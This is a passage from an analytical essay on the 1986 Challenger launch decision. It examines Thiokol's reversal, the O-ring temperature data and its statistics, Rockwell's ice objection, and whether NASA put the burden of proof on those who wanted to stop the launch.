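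Mason testified that the managers had considered only whether 29°F was acceptable. They had not asked how cold would be too cold, and he could not say what they would have done if the rings had turned out colder. General Donald Kutyna, another member of the Commission, asked why Thiokol couldn't have waited a day. Mason said they wouldn't have gained any more information. "You would have gained temperature," Kutyna replied. Lund's original recommendation would have avoided the uncertainty by waiting for warmer weather, but the managers were now trying to resolve it before morning.

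### The reversal and the fax

While Thiokol was off the line, McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz at Kennedy. He suggested launching in the late afternoon, when he expected temperatures of 48 to 50°F. Someone told him NASA had already rejected that idea because of weather or visibility at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic. McDonald assumed his colleagues were taking so long because they were calculating a lower limit, and he expected them to come back with 40°F.

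At about eleven Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. He conceded that the rings would be much colder than on 51-C, that they would be harder and take longer to seal, and that more gas might pass the primary. But he called the temperature data "not conclusive" for predicting blow-by, and he cited the threefold erosion margin and the position of the secondary ring in favor of launching. He concluded that Challenger's motors would not be significantly different from those on 51-C, even though the damage on 51-C was Boisjoly's main reason for wanting to wait.

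Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed or had further comments, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly was in the room in Utah and disagreed with parts of what he had just heard. He testified that he respected management's right to hear an engineer out and then decide, and that he saw no point in doing more than he already had. Mason did not tell NASA that his engineers were divided. He thought NASA's people would have inferred this from the voices they had heard earlier. Hardy knew Boisjoly was worried, but testified that he did not know how deep the division was.

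Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, thought he would normally have to approve it, but he told Mulloy he wouldn't sign. McDonald said he made that choice because he thought the decision belonged to the engineers who had the data, and he denied later newspaper reports that his supervisor had overruled him. Kilminster signed instead. The fax arrived at 11:27 according to McDonald's notes, but the Commission's chronology has Kilminster sending it at 11:45. McDonald was surprised that the recommendation set no minimum temperature.

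As they waited for the fax, McDonald went further than he had on the call. He said that if anything went wrong, he wouldn't want to be the one explaining to a board of inquiry why NASA had launched outside the conditions for which the motor was qualified. Nobody responded. He then gave three reasons why he would cancel the launch if he were launch director:

1. The cold could stop the O-rings from sealing.
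2. Storms had driven off the ships that were supposed to recover the boosters.
3. Ice was likely to form on the launch pad, with effects that he could not predict.

The NASA managers told McDonald these were not his problems, but that they would pass his concerns on "in an advisory capacity". When he brought in the fax, Mulloy and Reinartz were already on their call to Aldrich about the ships. Mulloy valued the parts they might lose at close to $1 million, and they talked briefly about the ice. McDonald heard nothing about the O-rings and assumed they had discussed them before he came in, but they had not.

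### Who never heard

At about five in the morning, Lucas asked Reinartz and Mulloy about the previous evening's problem. They told him that Thiokol and Marshall had resolved it and showed him the fax. Lucas learned that some people at Thiokol had at first wanted to wait for 53°F. He testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of the company's engineers opposed it. Lucas was not in the chain of command for the launch, and he did not tell Aldrich or Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, about the problem.

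Reinartz was in that chain. He spent hours that morning near Aldrich and Moore in the launch control room and never mentioned the call. Like Mulloy, he thought it should be handled at their own level. He said that if Thiokol had held to its recommendation, Marshall would have gone to Houston to explain why it was advising against launch. So Aldrich would have heard about Thiokol's objection only if the company had not withdrawn it half an hour later. Kutyna thought this was absurd. He told Mulloy that if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

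Another warning was lost in much the same way. Between seven and nine that morning, inspectors checking the pad for ice took infrared readings of about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. They did not report the readings because no launch criterion covered the boosters' surface temperature. Investigators later suspected the readings were several degrees off, but nobody had the chance to ask about them before liftoff at 11:38.

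Like Aldrich and Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and Kennedy's director Richard Smith testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. Thomas was sure he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of that limit. Aldrich said only that he would have reviewed the matter in detail. The Commission judged it highly unlikely that the people in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. The day after Rogers publicly called the process "clearly flawed", Lucas and four Marshall colleagues told reporters they thought it was a good one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

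### Why Thiokol changed its mind

Lund had presented the case against launching and then, within about two hours, voted to launch. He told the Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly, and that he had never heard comments from Marshall like those made that evening. Thiokol's people had started trying to prove that the motor would not work, but "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He realized only several days later that "the roles kind of switched".

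Boisjoly sensed from the tone of NASA's comments during the call that the burden of proof had shifted, and he thought his colleague's remark about "a shadow of a doubt" summed it up best. Feynman asked whether he had been trying to find proof that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly said yes. Feynman pointed out that five of the joints had not failed, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly had actually argued that the cold could delay sealing into a more dangerous period. He was correct, but his argument could not meet a demand for certainty.

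McDonald, who had been through many reviews, had the same impression. Marshall usually questioned him hard about tiny defects, such as a loss of vacuum while a nozzle part was curing, and made him explain why each one was safe. He found this unpleasant but thought it was right. He said that on 27 January "we had to prove it wasn't" ready. Mason thought the pressure was within the normal range, and Hardy considered the questioning typical of many earlier discussions. But Mason could not recall another time when Thiokol had advised against a launch and NASA had wanted to go ahead.

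These accounts are not entirely independent. On 14 February the astronaut Robert Crippen told the hearing that NASA's philosophy had always been "Prove to me we're ready to fly", and that this time it seemed to have become the opposite. Lund and McDonald were among the witnesses at that session. Eleven days later they described the evening in similar terms, and McDonald credited Crippen with the most accurate statement he had heard. Crippen may have given them the words for it, so three people using the same phrase is weaker evidence than if each had arrived at it separately. This doesn't make their experience false.

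The Commission concluded instead that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had a reason to keep Marshall happy, since McDonald had been in Huntsville the week before the launch negotiating the company's next contract. But Mason testified that cost had no bearing on the decision, that nobody discussed the schedule in the caucus, and that the managers had considered only flight safety. He admitted that the company took pride in having supported every launch so far and wanted to keep doing so.

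The Commission's finding about motive is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, and it fits well with Lund's account. A supplier that wants to please its customer is likely to take the customer's doubts about its advice seriously. Thiokol's managers could have stopped the launch by repeating their first answer, but they took Marshall's disagreement as a reason to justify that answer again, and gave it up when they couldn't.

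## What the O-ring data could and could not prove

Thiokol's engineers had one afternoon to show that cold threatened the booster joint, and most of their evidence came from two flights and a bench test. The program's records contained much better evidence about temperature, but nobody had put it together. Even the full record could not have shown that Challenger would fail, because the flight probably had a better than even chance of surviving.

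### Two flights and a bench test

The engineers knew the O-ring temperatures for only two earlier flights, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F, according to Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002). Boisjoly was defending his own conduct in that paper, so it isn't neutral, but it details what the engineers thought they were arguing. On both flights, hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, but the soot on 61-A was light gray and covered only 30 to 40 degrees of arc, far less than the black soot on 51-C. More soot meant that more gas had got through before the ring sealed.

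That was a reasonable argument, but two flights can differ in many ways besides temperature, such as the condition of the putty or the fit of the joints. Robison and colleagues concede that two instances "do not generally provide powerful grounds for an inference".

On the call, 61-A served as a counterexample and was more persuasive than it should have been. Blow-by on a warm day shows that cold isn't the only cause of blow-by, but it doesn't show that cold is harmless, just as lung cancer in people who never smoked doesn't show that cigarettes are safe. If anything, it was a reason to worry about flying at any temperature. Robison and colleagues write that the engineers believed this, but had already made the argument to NASA in August 1985 and lost. The charts from that briefing don't support this account, since they include the conclusion that it was safe to keep flying.

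Nobody on the call proposed grounding the shuttle, so the engineers had to pick a minimum launch temperature. Their limit of 53°F was awkward because it would have allowed another launch just as cold as the one that had frightened them most.

They also had results from an experiment Arnold Thompson ran in early 1985. He squeezed an O-ring into a groove between two flat plates, brought the assembly to a chosen temperature, and pulled the plates 0.030 inches apart, somewhat more slowly than a joint opens in flight. At 100°F the ring kept touching both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended.

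The plate results were good evidence that cold rings recover slowly, but a poor guide to when a joint would fail. A real joint opens fully in about 0.6 seconds, so if the plates had behaved like a booster, gas would have poured past the rings on ordinary 75°F days, which usually didn't happen. In a motor, gas pressure pushes the ring into the gap, but the plates applied no such pressure. Nobody knew how much the pressure would help a ring at 29°F. The military specification for the rubber didn't settle the matter either, because it allowed use down to −50°F only if someone verified the rubber for the particular application.

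### Five joints that held

At the Rogers Commission's hearings, Feynman reminded Boisjoly that five joints had held, presumably meaning five of Challenger's six field joints. The engineers' actual claim was therefore about the probability of failure, which is much harder to demonstrate than a failure that has already happened.

Suppose each field joint had a 1 in 50 chance of failing in the cold, independently of the others. With six joints, the shuttle would have had about an 11 percent chance of at least one failing. Even if Thiokol had been able to test-fire full-size cold joints one after another, it would have needed about 34 of them for an even chance of seeing one fail. The first dozen would probably all have held, and by then most people would have concluded that the cold didn't matter.

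### The record of 23 flights

The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger's last mission. The boosters from the fourth flight sank, so engineers could inspect the joints from only 23 flights. The Rogers Commission's table of O-ring problems lists damage or signs of heat in the field joints on seven of those flights.

| Mission | Launch | Joint temperature | What inspectors found in the field joints |
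|---|---|---|---|
| 51-C | January 1985 | 53°F | Erosion and blow-by in two joints, heat on one secondary ring |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in one joint |
| 61-C | January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in one joint |
| 41-C | April 1984 | 63°F | Signs of heat in one joint, no erosion |
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion in one joint |
| 41-D | August 1984 | 70°F | Erosion in one joint |
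| 61-A | October 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by in two joints |

The seven flights with joint damage show little pattern on their own. There were two damaged joints at 53°F, two at 75°F, and others in between. The Commission found that the managers had compared only the flights with damage. The other sixteen flights all launched at 66°F or above, so all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer ones. (The Commission wrote three of twenty because it counted the flight whose boosters sank.) Published copies of the table give different temperatures for two undamaged flights, but both were warm in either version.

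If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random seven of the 23. There are 8,855 ways to pick four flights out of 23, and 35 of those picks contain only damaged flights. The chance that the four coldest flights would all be damaged is therefore 35 in 8,855, or about 0.4 percent.

That figure overstates the evidence because the test was chosen after the fact. The cutoff falls after the four coldest flights only because the fifth-coldest had no damage. Anyone who tries enough cutoffs and possible causes, such as putty batches or reused segments, will eventually find a pattern this striking by chance.

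There was already reason to suspect temperature, though. Thiokol had linked cold to the blow-by on 51-C in February 1985, and Thompson's plates gave an independent reason to believe it. The nine shuttle flights between 51-C and Challenger are a fairer test. The only cold one, 61-C, came back with an eroded ring, while seven of the eight warm ones had clean field joints. This fits the theory but is weak evidence, because with two damaged flights among nine, the coldest would be one of them 22 percent of the time by chance.

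The result also depends on what counts as damage. Mission 41-C is listed as damaged only because of a footnote about heat. Without it, there are six damaged flights, including the three coldest. By chance alone, all three of the coldest flights would be among those six about 1.1 percent of the time.

A more serious problem is that all four cold flights had the 200-psi leak check, which could leave holes in the putty. But eleven warm flights had it too. Of those fifteen flights, six had field-joint damage. (The Commission wrote that over half did, but its table lists only six.) The six included all four cold flights. If temperature had no effect, the chance of that would be 15 in 1,365, again about 1.1 percent. The stronger check may well have caused some of the damage, but it doesn't explain why the cold flights had so much of it.

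The best evidence against the engineers came from ground tests. Thiokol fired eight test motors with joints at 61°F or colder. The Commission's table lists the coldest at 40°F and shows no field-joint damage for any of them. Robison and colleagues argue that these firings counted in the rings' favor, because a motor strapped down on its side undergoes more stress than one in flight. But a test motor had half as many field joints as a shuttle, and in at least some of the tests technicians had smoothed the putty by hand. Cold may have been dangerous mainly when a hole in the putty let gas reach the ring. That would explain why the ground firings and the flights gave different results, but it was only a guess. The engineers had asked for tests of the putty and, by their account, nobody approved any.

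Four flights are too few to support the Commission's conclusion that O-ring damage was "almost a certainty" below 65°F. All four flights launched below that temperature had damage, but even if the true rate were one in two, that would happen one time in sixteen.

### From damage to disaster

All of these flights had landed safely, so a link between cold and damage did not by itself show how likely Challenger was to be lost. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, tried to estimate that from the same 23 flights. They used logistic regression to fit a curve showing how the chance of damage changed with temperature, and found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They then estimated that the chance of damage ending in catastrophe was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the Commission's figure for Challenger's joints, and at least 2 percent at 60°F. By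 these estimates, waiting for a mild day would have removed most of the risk.

A similar calculation appears in the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit's *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, which the National Research Council published in 1988. It is useful because it lays out every step:

1. **Erosion of the primary ring.** Each degree of cooling raised the odds of erosion by about 19 percent. At 53°F the fitted curve predicts erosion in two of the six field joints, which is what 51-C had. At 31°F it gives each joint a 95 percent chance of erosion.
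2. **Blow-by.** Gas had got past about 29 percent of eroded primary rings.
3. **Erosion of the secondary ring.** This had followed in two of seven cases of erosion with blow-by, or about 29 percent.
4. **Failure of the secondary ring.** Nobody had data on this step, because no eroded secondary ring had ever failed.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first three steps gives about an 8 percent chance, for each joint, that gas would erode both rings. The committee did not settle on a probability for the fourth step, the failure of an eroded secondary ring. Assuming one in four eroded secondary rings would fail, it estimated a 1 to 12 percent chance of losing at least one joint on the flight, with 90 percent confidence. If all of them would fail, its formula gives a range of about 4 to 40 percent.

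The first step was also uncertain. The committee estimated a 90 percent interval for erosion at 31°F of 50 to 100 percent, and warned readers to treat the exercise only as an illustration of the method. The 23 flights covered a 28-degree range, from 53 to 81°F, and Challenger's joints were 22 degrees colder than the coldest of them. Predicting erosion at 31°F therefore meant extending the curve well beyond the data and assuming that it kept its shape. The model also showed no clear effect of leak-check pressure after adjusting for temperature. The committee called this curious because the Commission had blamed the pressure for much of the erosion.

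Some accounts of the accident give a much higher figure. Ethical Systems' page on Max Bazerman's book *The Power of Noticing* quotes him as writing that the full data predict a "greater than 99 percent chance of failure". That is about right if failure means damage to at least one ring, because a 95 percent chance of erosion in each of six joints made some erosion practically certain. But shuttles had returned safely with eroded field-joint rings five times.

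If the estimated 13 percent chance of failure is roughly correct, Challenger had nearly seven chances in eight of surviving the cold. Nobody could have met a demand to prove that the joint would fail, even with data from all 23 flights and a statistician's help.

### The graph nobody drew

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In his book *Visual Explanations* (1997), he complained that the engineers had shown temperatures for only two of the 24 flights and had left out the undamaged flights. Six of the 13 charts had no data on ring temperature or damage, and six of the other seven didn't relate the two. Vice's *Could Better Data Design Have Prevented Challenger* repeats another of his complaints, that the engineers listed the flights by date instead of by temperature.

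Tufte drew the graph he thought the engineers should have shown, with temperature along the bottom and a damage score up the side. Mission 51-C scored 11 and 61-A scored 4. With that graph, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". He also thought the engineers had weakened their case by concentrating on blow-by. If they had talked about erosion, 61-A would not have been a counterexample, because its field joints had no erosion.

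Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers couldn't have drawn the graph because they didn't have the temperatures. Boisjoly had included launch-day air temperatures in a list of data he requested in September 1985, but he received none of it. Air temperatures would not have been enough anyway, because when 51-C launched, the air was at 64°F but its rings were at only 53°F after days of cold weather. A graph based on air temperatures would have put the worst flight at 64°F and blurred the pattern.

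They also defend the focus on blow-by, because gas erodes an unsealed ring much faster than a sealed one. Boisjoly feared that a cold ring would not seal in time, so blow-by was the right thing to look at, even though it gave the other side a counterexample.

The reply is convincing on both points, but it accuses Tufte of mixing up air and ring temperatures even though the Commission published its figures as joint temperatures. More importantly, its list of seven troubled flights omits 41-B and 41-C, two of the four coldest, even though Thiokol itself had filed a problem report on the erosion in 41-B. The engineers also knew the launch dates, and anyone comparing those with the inspection reports could have seen that all three shuttles flown in January or February had field-joint damage.

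Tufte was probably too confident that the graph would have stopped the launch. Thiokol's managers had recommended launch even on the assumption that cold would slow the primary ring, and a graph of past damage would not have refuted their reasoning, since no shuttle on it had been lost. But it would have made 61-A look like an exception and made it much harder to call the temperature data "not conclusive". That might have kept Lund on the engineers' side, where he started the evening.

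Business schools teach a version of this problem with Carter Racing, a case by Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin that disguises the O-ring record as engine trouble in a racing car. Students must decide whether to race on an unusually cold day. They get a graph of the races in which a gasket failed, which shows no obvious link with temperature. The link appears only if they ask about the races in which nothing went wrong. Bazerman draws the same lesson from Challenger, writing in a passage quoted by Ethical Systems that the engineers and managers "limited themselves to the data in the room". The lesson is sound, but the criticism is unfair to Boisjoly, who had asked for the missing temperatures four months earlier.

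### What the engineers could prove

The engineers could, however, show that nobody had proved the joint safe at 29°F, and Lund's first recommendation required only that. They did not need to explain the soot on 61-A or know exactly how cold caused damage.

The evidence that the joint would seal was no better. The ground firings went no lower than 40°F, and Thiokol itself was wary of its two small-scale tests at 30°F. A reviewer who wanted proof that the joint would seal could have rejected both as inconclusive, as Marshall did with Boisjoly's soot evidence.

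Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern, but this defeated his argument against launching only if he had to prove the launch dangerous. Nobody at Marshall could supply the number either, so if Mulloy had to prove the launch safe, its absence counted against launching.

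## Whether NASA really demanded proof of danger

Mulloy denied that he had ever asked Thiokol to prove the joint would fail. The Rogers Commission's chapter on the decision quotes nobody at NASA telling the engineers to prove the launch unsafe, although managers do so in the popular version of the story. That description comes from Boisjoly, Lund and McDonald, who were explaining afterwards how the call had felt and how it had affected their thinking.

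The Commission found that NASA appeared to have demanded proof of danger in a dispute over ice on the launch pad, which took place on the morning of the launch with a contractor other than Thiokol. Its four findings on the O-ring decision criticize the decision-making process, the waiving of launch constraints, Marshall's habit of keeping problems to itself, and Thiokol's wish to please a customer, but none mentions the burden of proof.

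### The engineers' case

Nobody at NASA had to say "prove it will fail" for the engineers to be right that NASA demanded proof of danger. Lund wanted to wait because he didn't know how far below 53°F the joint would still work, and he told investigators that Marshall did not accept this reason. Rejecting uncertainty as a reason to wait amounts to asking for proof that the joint will fail, because that is the only reason left.

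The Thiokol witnesses may have borrowed their phrasing from one another, or from Crippen at the February hearing. But two people at Marshall noticed before the launch that Marshall and Thiokol had switched their usual roles. Dunar and Waring report in *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of *Power to Explore*, that William Riehl, a materials engineer in Huntsville, wrote in his notes, "did you ever expect to see MSFC want to fly when MTI-Wasatch didn't?" (MSFC is Marshall, and MTI-Wasatch is Thiokol's Utah operation.) At Kennedy, Cecil Houston told a Thiokol manager that the reversal surprised him because Marshall was usually more conservative than its contractor.

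Riehl's and Houston's remarks are valuable because neither man knew how the flight would end. But they are about which side was more cautious, not which side had to supply the proof. Marshall could have been unusually keen to fly without asking more of Thiokol than usual. So the remarks confirm that the evening was strange, but only partly confirm Lund's explanation of why.

### The managers' case

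Mulloy believed that Marshall had kept to its traditional role of questioning the contractor. Frank Adams, his deputy, said the questioning was the same as in thousands of other meetings he had attended. Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project, said people at Marshall were free to recommend whatever they liked, but "you've got to be able to stand the heat". Mason told investigators that Hardy's and Mulloy's sharp remarks had made little difference to him. He thought the remarks had probably affected the engineers more than the managers, who were used to such comments.

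The managers also argued that if anyone had broken with tradition that night, it was Thiokol. The company hadn't told Marshall that its top managers were in the room in Utah, or that they had overruled their own engineers. When Reinartz asked for other views, the dissenters said nothing.

Dunar and Waring are sympathetic to this side. They argue that the Commission oversimplified events and distorted the written record of the joint's hazards. They are probably right that the managers sincerely believed the joint was safe. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why Marshall asked Thiokol about the cold, or why Hardy promised not to launch over the company's objection.

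But in their account of the managers' defense, the reasons for flying with damaged rings dated from the second shuttle flight, and only hard data could have justified abandoning them or asking higher levels for a delay. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop, though the managers saw it as ordinary engineering discipline. Mulloy said the risk on 28 January was essentially the one they had been taking ever since they first saw erosion.

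The same chapter shows that ordinary questioning could silence people. While Thiokol was off the line, Hardy discussed the data with several of his senior advisers in Huntsville, and they all agreed with him. At one point he said, "for God's sake, don't let me make a dumb mistake." Ben Powers, a Marshall motor engineer who was listening in Huntsville, had already told his boss and the boosters' chief engineer that he supported Thiokol "100 percent" and thought it was too cold to launch. His boss did not tell Hardy, and Powers thought it would be wrong to go over his boss's head. The next morning, Powers told a colleague that the astronauts had no better than a fifty-fifty chance.

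Hardy didn't poll Marshall's own engineers, and he might have stopped the launch if he had known that one of them agreed with Thiokol. Wear conceded that once the boss had spoken, people "might quiet down".

### Vaughan and the rules of evidence

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Diane Vaughan suggested how both sides could be telling the truth. She argued that NASA's engineering culture required quantitative data for any recommendation and gave little weight to observation and intuition without it. Boisjoly had photographs of soot and a conviction that cold was "away from goodness", but no numbers. His case failed under the usual rules, which Thiokol's engineers also worked under, so Marshall's managers did not need to invent a special test for him.

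Boisjoly's description of Marshall supports this. He later said that its engineers followed the lead of their director, William Lucas, and would decide only on a "complete, fully documented, verifiable set of data". People who expect that standard will hear "quantify your concern" as a routine question, even when the person being asked can't meet the standard and hears a demand for the impossible.

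Vaughan later described, in her chapter of *NASA Cultures*, how tight budgets had turned the technical culture of the Apollo years into a "culture of production". People still did careful engineering, but they also had to meet schedules, respect the hierarchy and follow procedure. She wrote that because they had followed all the rules, they were convinced they had done everything possible for safety. Her account fits Powers, who left the matter with his boss, and Mulloy, who saw no need to tell Aldrich about an objection that broke no launch criterion.

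Her account explains why Marshall rejected the engineers' case better than it explains why Marshall accepted the managers'. If NASA had really required data for any recommendation, it would have had to reject Thiokol's second recommendation too, which by Mason's own account rested on judgment. Yet Marshall accepted that recommendation about half an hour after rejecting the engineers' judgment as a reason to wait.

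As a defender of Vaughan could point out, data from 24 flights and years of tests supported the launch recommendation, but none of those flights had been nearly as cold. The same rule formally applied to everyone, but those arguing for launch could use a record built up since 1977, while those arguing against it had one afternoon to prepare their case.

### What Thiokol told Congress

On 17 June 1986 Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, gave the company's official account to the House Committee on Science and Technology. He said that NASA had questioned the first recommendation and that "our engineers could not prove that it was unsafe to fly" below 53°F. He then said, in a sentence beginning with "Thus", that the managers had judged the boosters safe to fly.

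That "thus" is bad logic, because failing to prove that something is dangerous shows that it is safe only if you already presumed it was safe. Boisjoly had complained about this same reasoning. Locke used it to defend the managers, apparently without noticing the flaw, which makes his account better evidence for Boisjoly's side on this point than Boisjoly's own.

Locke isn't a perfect witness, because he had not been on the call and Thiokol stood to gain from a story in which NASA's questions started the trouble. Edwin Garrison, who ran Thiokol's aerospace group, had interviewed the people involved. He testified that the managers who made the decision had each told him they felt no pressure from NASA, though he believed most of the engineers had felt it. Garrison also said that Thiokol had a strong financial reason to be careful, since it would lose a great deal of money if a shuttle flight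 went wrong.

Kilminster called NASA's questions "perceptive" and gave the committee positive reasons for launching, including the small-scale tests at 30°F and the margin for erosion. If he believed those reasons at the time, he thought he had shown that the launch was safe. His case was weak, but accepting weak evidence of safety is a different mistake from demanding strong evidence of danger. A manager could have made both mistakes in the same half hour, and Lund probably did.

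### Rockwell and the ice

Meanwhile, workers at Kennedy left water running slowly through the launch tower's pipes to stop them from bursting, because they could not drain the pipes so close to launch. They had never done this before. Wind and cold turned the water to ice over much of the tower, and the icicles were about two feet long at the level where the crew boarded.

Rockwell International, which built the orbiter, worried that ice could break the tiles that protected it from the heat of reentry. If a tile broke at launch, the crew might not find out until they were on their way home. The transcript of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's hearing on 27 February 1986 shows that engineers could calculate where falling icicles would land. In that morning's wind, the ice would travel only about halfway from the tower to the shuttle.

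Rockwell could not calculate what would happen when the boosters lit. A booster sucks in air as it ignites, an effect called *aspiration*, and on earlier launches Rockwell had seen this pull objects into the hole beneath the boosters. Rockwell had never seen it happen to anything as far away as the tower, but the tower had never been covered in ice at a launch. NASA's chart of where the ice would fall carried a note that it did not include aspiration.

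At 8:45 a.m. Florida time, Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's shuttle division, called his managers at Kennedy from California. He told them to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell felt it was not safe to launch. Fifteen minutes later they met with Arnold Aldrich.

Robert Glaysher, who spoke for Rockwell, first said the company could not "100 percent assure" that it was safe to fly, then quickly corrected this to "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly." He testified that he repeated the statement several times and that Rockwell had never taken such a position before. His colleague Al Martin pointed out that crews walked the pad before every launch to pick up stray nuts, bolts and rocks, and that an icicle could do similar damage.

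Aldrich remembered a milder objection. By his account, Glaysher did not dispute NASA's calculations or ask him to stop the launch, but would not give an "unqualified go" because the ice added a small risk that nobody could quantify. Horace Lamberth, the director of shuttle engineering at Kennedy, told investigators that the objection didn't sound like Rockwell's usual way of saying no. Charles Stevenson, who led the ice inspection team, thought Rockwell was concerned but not strongly opposed.

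During the meeting, Aldrich called Thomas Moser, the head of engineering at Johnson, who agreed with NASA's other engineers that the launch should proceed. Moser also called John Peller, Rockwell's vice president for engineering. As Peller recalled, Moser asked whether he thought the ice was *likely* to do damage serious enough to threaten the vehicle. Peller answered that it was probably unlikely, but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen.

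Moser's question comes closer to a request for proof of danger than any other quoted in the Rogers Commission's chapter. An engineer who thought the ice had a one-in-twenty chance of destroying the orbiter would have had to answer no to it. Peller told investigators that he had never used the words "no-go". He had said that Rockwell could not prove it was safe, and "normally that's what we were asked to do".

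General Kutyna objected to this, telling Petrone that the question before a launch is whether you are go or no-go, and that "maybe" isn't an answer. He had a point, since Glaysher could have said "no-go" and apparently never did. But whether "we cannot assure that it is safe" means no depends on who has to prove what. It is a complete objection if someone must show that a launch is safe before it can happen, but only a comment if the launch will go ahead unless someone stops it. Rockwell's managers seem to have assumed the first rule, and NASA's the second.

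### What NASA did about the ice

NASA's managers took the ice seriously. Engineers in Florida and Houston separately calculated where it would fall and found that it would miss the orbiter even in a stronger wind. Films of earlier launches had shown debris flying up from the water troughs under the boosters, so the inspection team judged ice there unacceptable, broke it up and removed it. Aldrich ordered one more inspection as close to launch as possible. He also told his superior, Jesse Moore, that Rockwell had given only a qualified answer.

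The ice is a clearer test than the teleconference of whether NASA demanded proof of danger, because Aldrich and Moore heard about Rockwell's objection and still launched. They never heard about Thiokol's objection, so nobody can say for certain how they would have treated it.

NASA officials were most careful about the dangers they could calculate or had already seen on film. Aspiration was the main danger that fit neither description. Stevenson testified that his team was content to launch "once the opinion had developed" that aspiration would not draw in the ice from the tower. Neither he nor Aldrich described any calculation behind that opinion.

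Aldrich also defended the decision by citing the program's history. Every shuttle had come back with some tile damage. In the early years, ice from the fuel tank had caused a lot of it, and NASA kept flying while it spent $40 million on changes to the tank. He thought managers had weighed those risks carefully. Marshall had used much the same argument for flying with eroded O-rings.

The Rogers Commission was uncomfortable with both sides. It found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and agreed with Aldrich that it was hard to read as advice not to launch. It noted that Rockwell made no further objections after the nine o'clock meeting, although NASA had asked everyone to contact Aldrich or Moore with any weather objections. Petrone testified that he was disappointed when the countdown resumed but felt he had done all he could, and Boisjoly had said almost the same thing about the night before.

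The Commission also called the decision to launch questionable, writing that NASA "appeared to be requiring a contractor to prove that it was not safe to ...". This finding was tentative and concerned ice, so quoting it as a verdict on the O-rings is a mistake. In the next sentence, the Commission determined that the ice had not caused the accident and declined to say that NASA had overridden a recommendation against launching. The finding is still good evidence of how NASA's managers handled doubt that week, because within about twelve hours two contractors had told two different groups of managers that they could not vouch for the launch.

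### Four claims in one

"NASA demanded proof of danger" could mean at least four different things, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

NASA certainly asked for evidence, and nobody disputes it. Someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern and then asked again for data. Such requests are harmless in themselves, because a good reviewer asks for evidence whether the recommendation is to launch or to wait.

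In the argument on the phone, NASA set a stricter standard for stopping than for going. The participants spent up to an hour and three quarters on the recommendation to wait, including presenting the charts, and about fifteen minutes on the recommendation to launch. In the surviving accounts, Marshall's managers asked whether anyone disagreed with the recommendation to launch and requested a copy in writing, but they did not challenge the reasoning, though much of it was open to challenge. McDonald told the House committee that about five of the nine points on the page Kilminster signed were reasons *not* to launch.

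Mulloy could not have defended his own evidence against the questions that Boisjoly faced. When he cited the two small-scale tests at 30°F to the Commission, Sally Ride got him to concede that they had not used an actual joint. When he cited a ground firing at 40°F, Arthur Walker, a physicist on the Commission, reminded him that the putty had been smoothed. Mulloy also cited 150 pressure tests of motor cases with a simulated cold ring, at about 35°F, but he did not have those figures on the night of the decision.

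Hardy's promise not to launch against Thiokol's recommendation is the best evidence that NASA did not demand proof of danger, because it gave Thiokol a veto that required no proof. Thiokol also had to sign a recommendation to launch, but not an objection, so NASA's formal rule still favored caution. Thiokol faced a stricter standard in persuading Marshall that its objection was reasonable, which it didn't need to do but evidently felt it had to.

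There is no good evidence that anyone intended to reverse the burden of proof. Marshall asked about the cold before Thiokol raised it, and Aldrich sent inspectors back to the pad when he could have let the matter drop. Lund did not notice that the roles had switched until several days later, which would be odd if anyone had announced it. Mulloy deliberately resisted a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, but he could have thought 53°F was a bad permanent rule without wanting proof that the next day's flight would fail. His denial is self-interested, but it is also what we would expect from someone who honestly thought the safety of the joint was already settled.

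What NASA said probably had the effect of a demand for proof of danger on Lund, who said he gave way because he couldn't prove that the motor would fail. Locke described the company as a whole in nearly the same terms. The effect on Mason and Kilminster is harder to judge, because both said they had positive reasons to think the launch was safe.

Lund's change of mind may have been enough on its own for Kilminster to recommend a launch. Kilminster had told Mulloy that he could not do so against the engineers' advice, and Lund was the vice president for engineering. Kilminster told the House committee that he took the remark about changing hats to mean that someone had to turn the engineers' differing opinions into one engineering decision, and that this was Lund's job. Once Lund agreed to launch, Kilminster could treat the engineering advice as having changed, even though Boisjoly and Thompson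 had not changed their minds.

NASA could launch without anyone at Rockwell changing their mind about the ice. Rockwell said it could not assure a safe launch, and NASA's managers had no calculation to settle what aspiration would do to the ice, but they resumed the countdown.

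## How the burden of proof decides when evidence is thin

Suppose one agency stops a launch only if someone shows with 95 percent confidence that the cold is dangerous, and another launches only if someone shows with the same confidence that it isn't. Both stop if the evidence makes danger 97 percent likely, and both launch if it makes danger 2 percent likely. Between 5 and 95 percent, they make opposite decisions even when they agree completely about the evidence. The Challenger evidence, which was soot on two flights and a bench test, would leave most reasonable people somewhere in that range.

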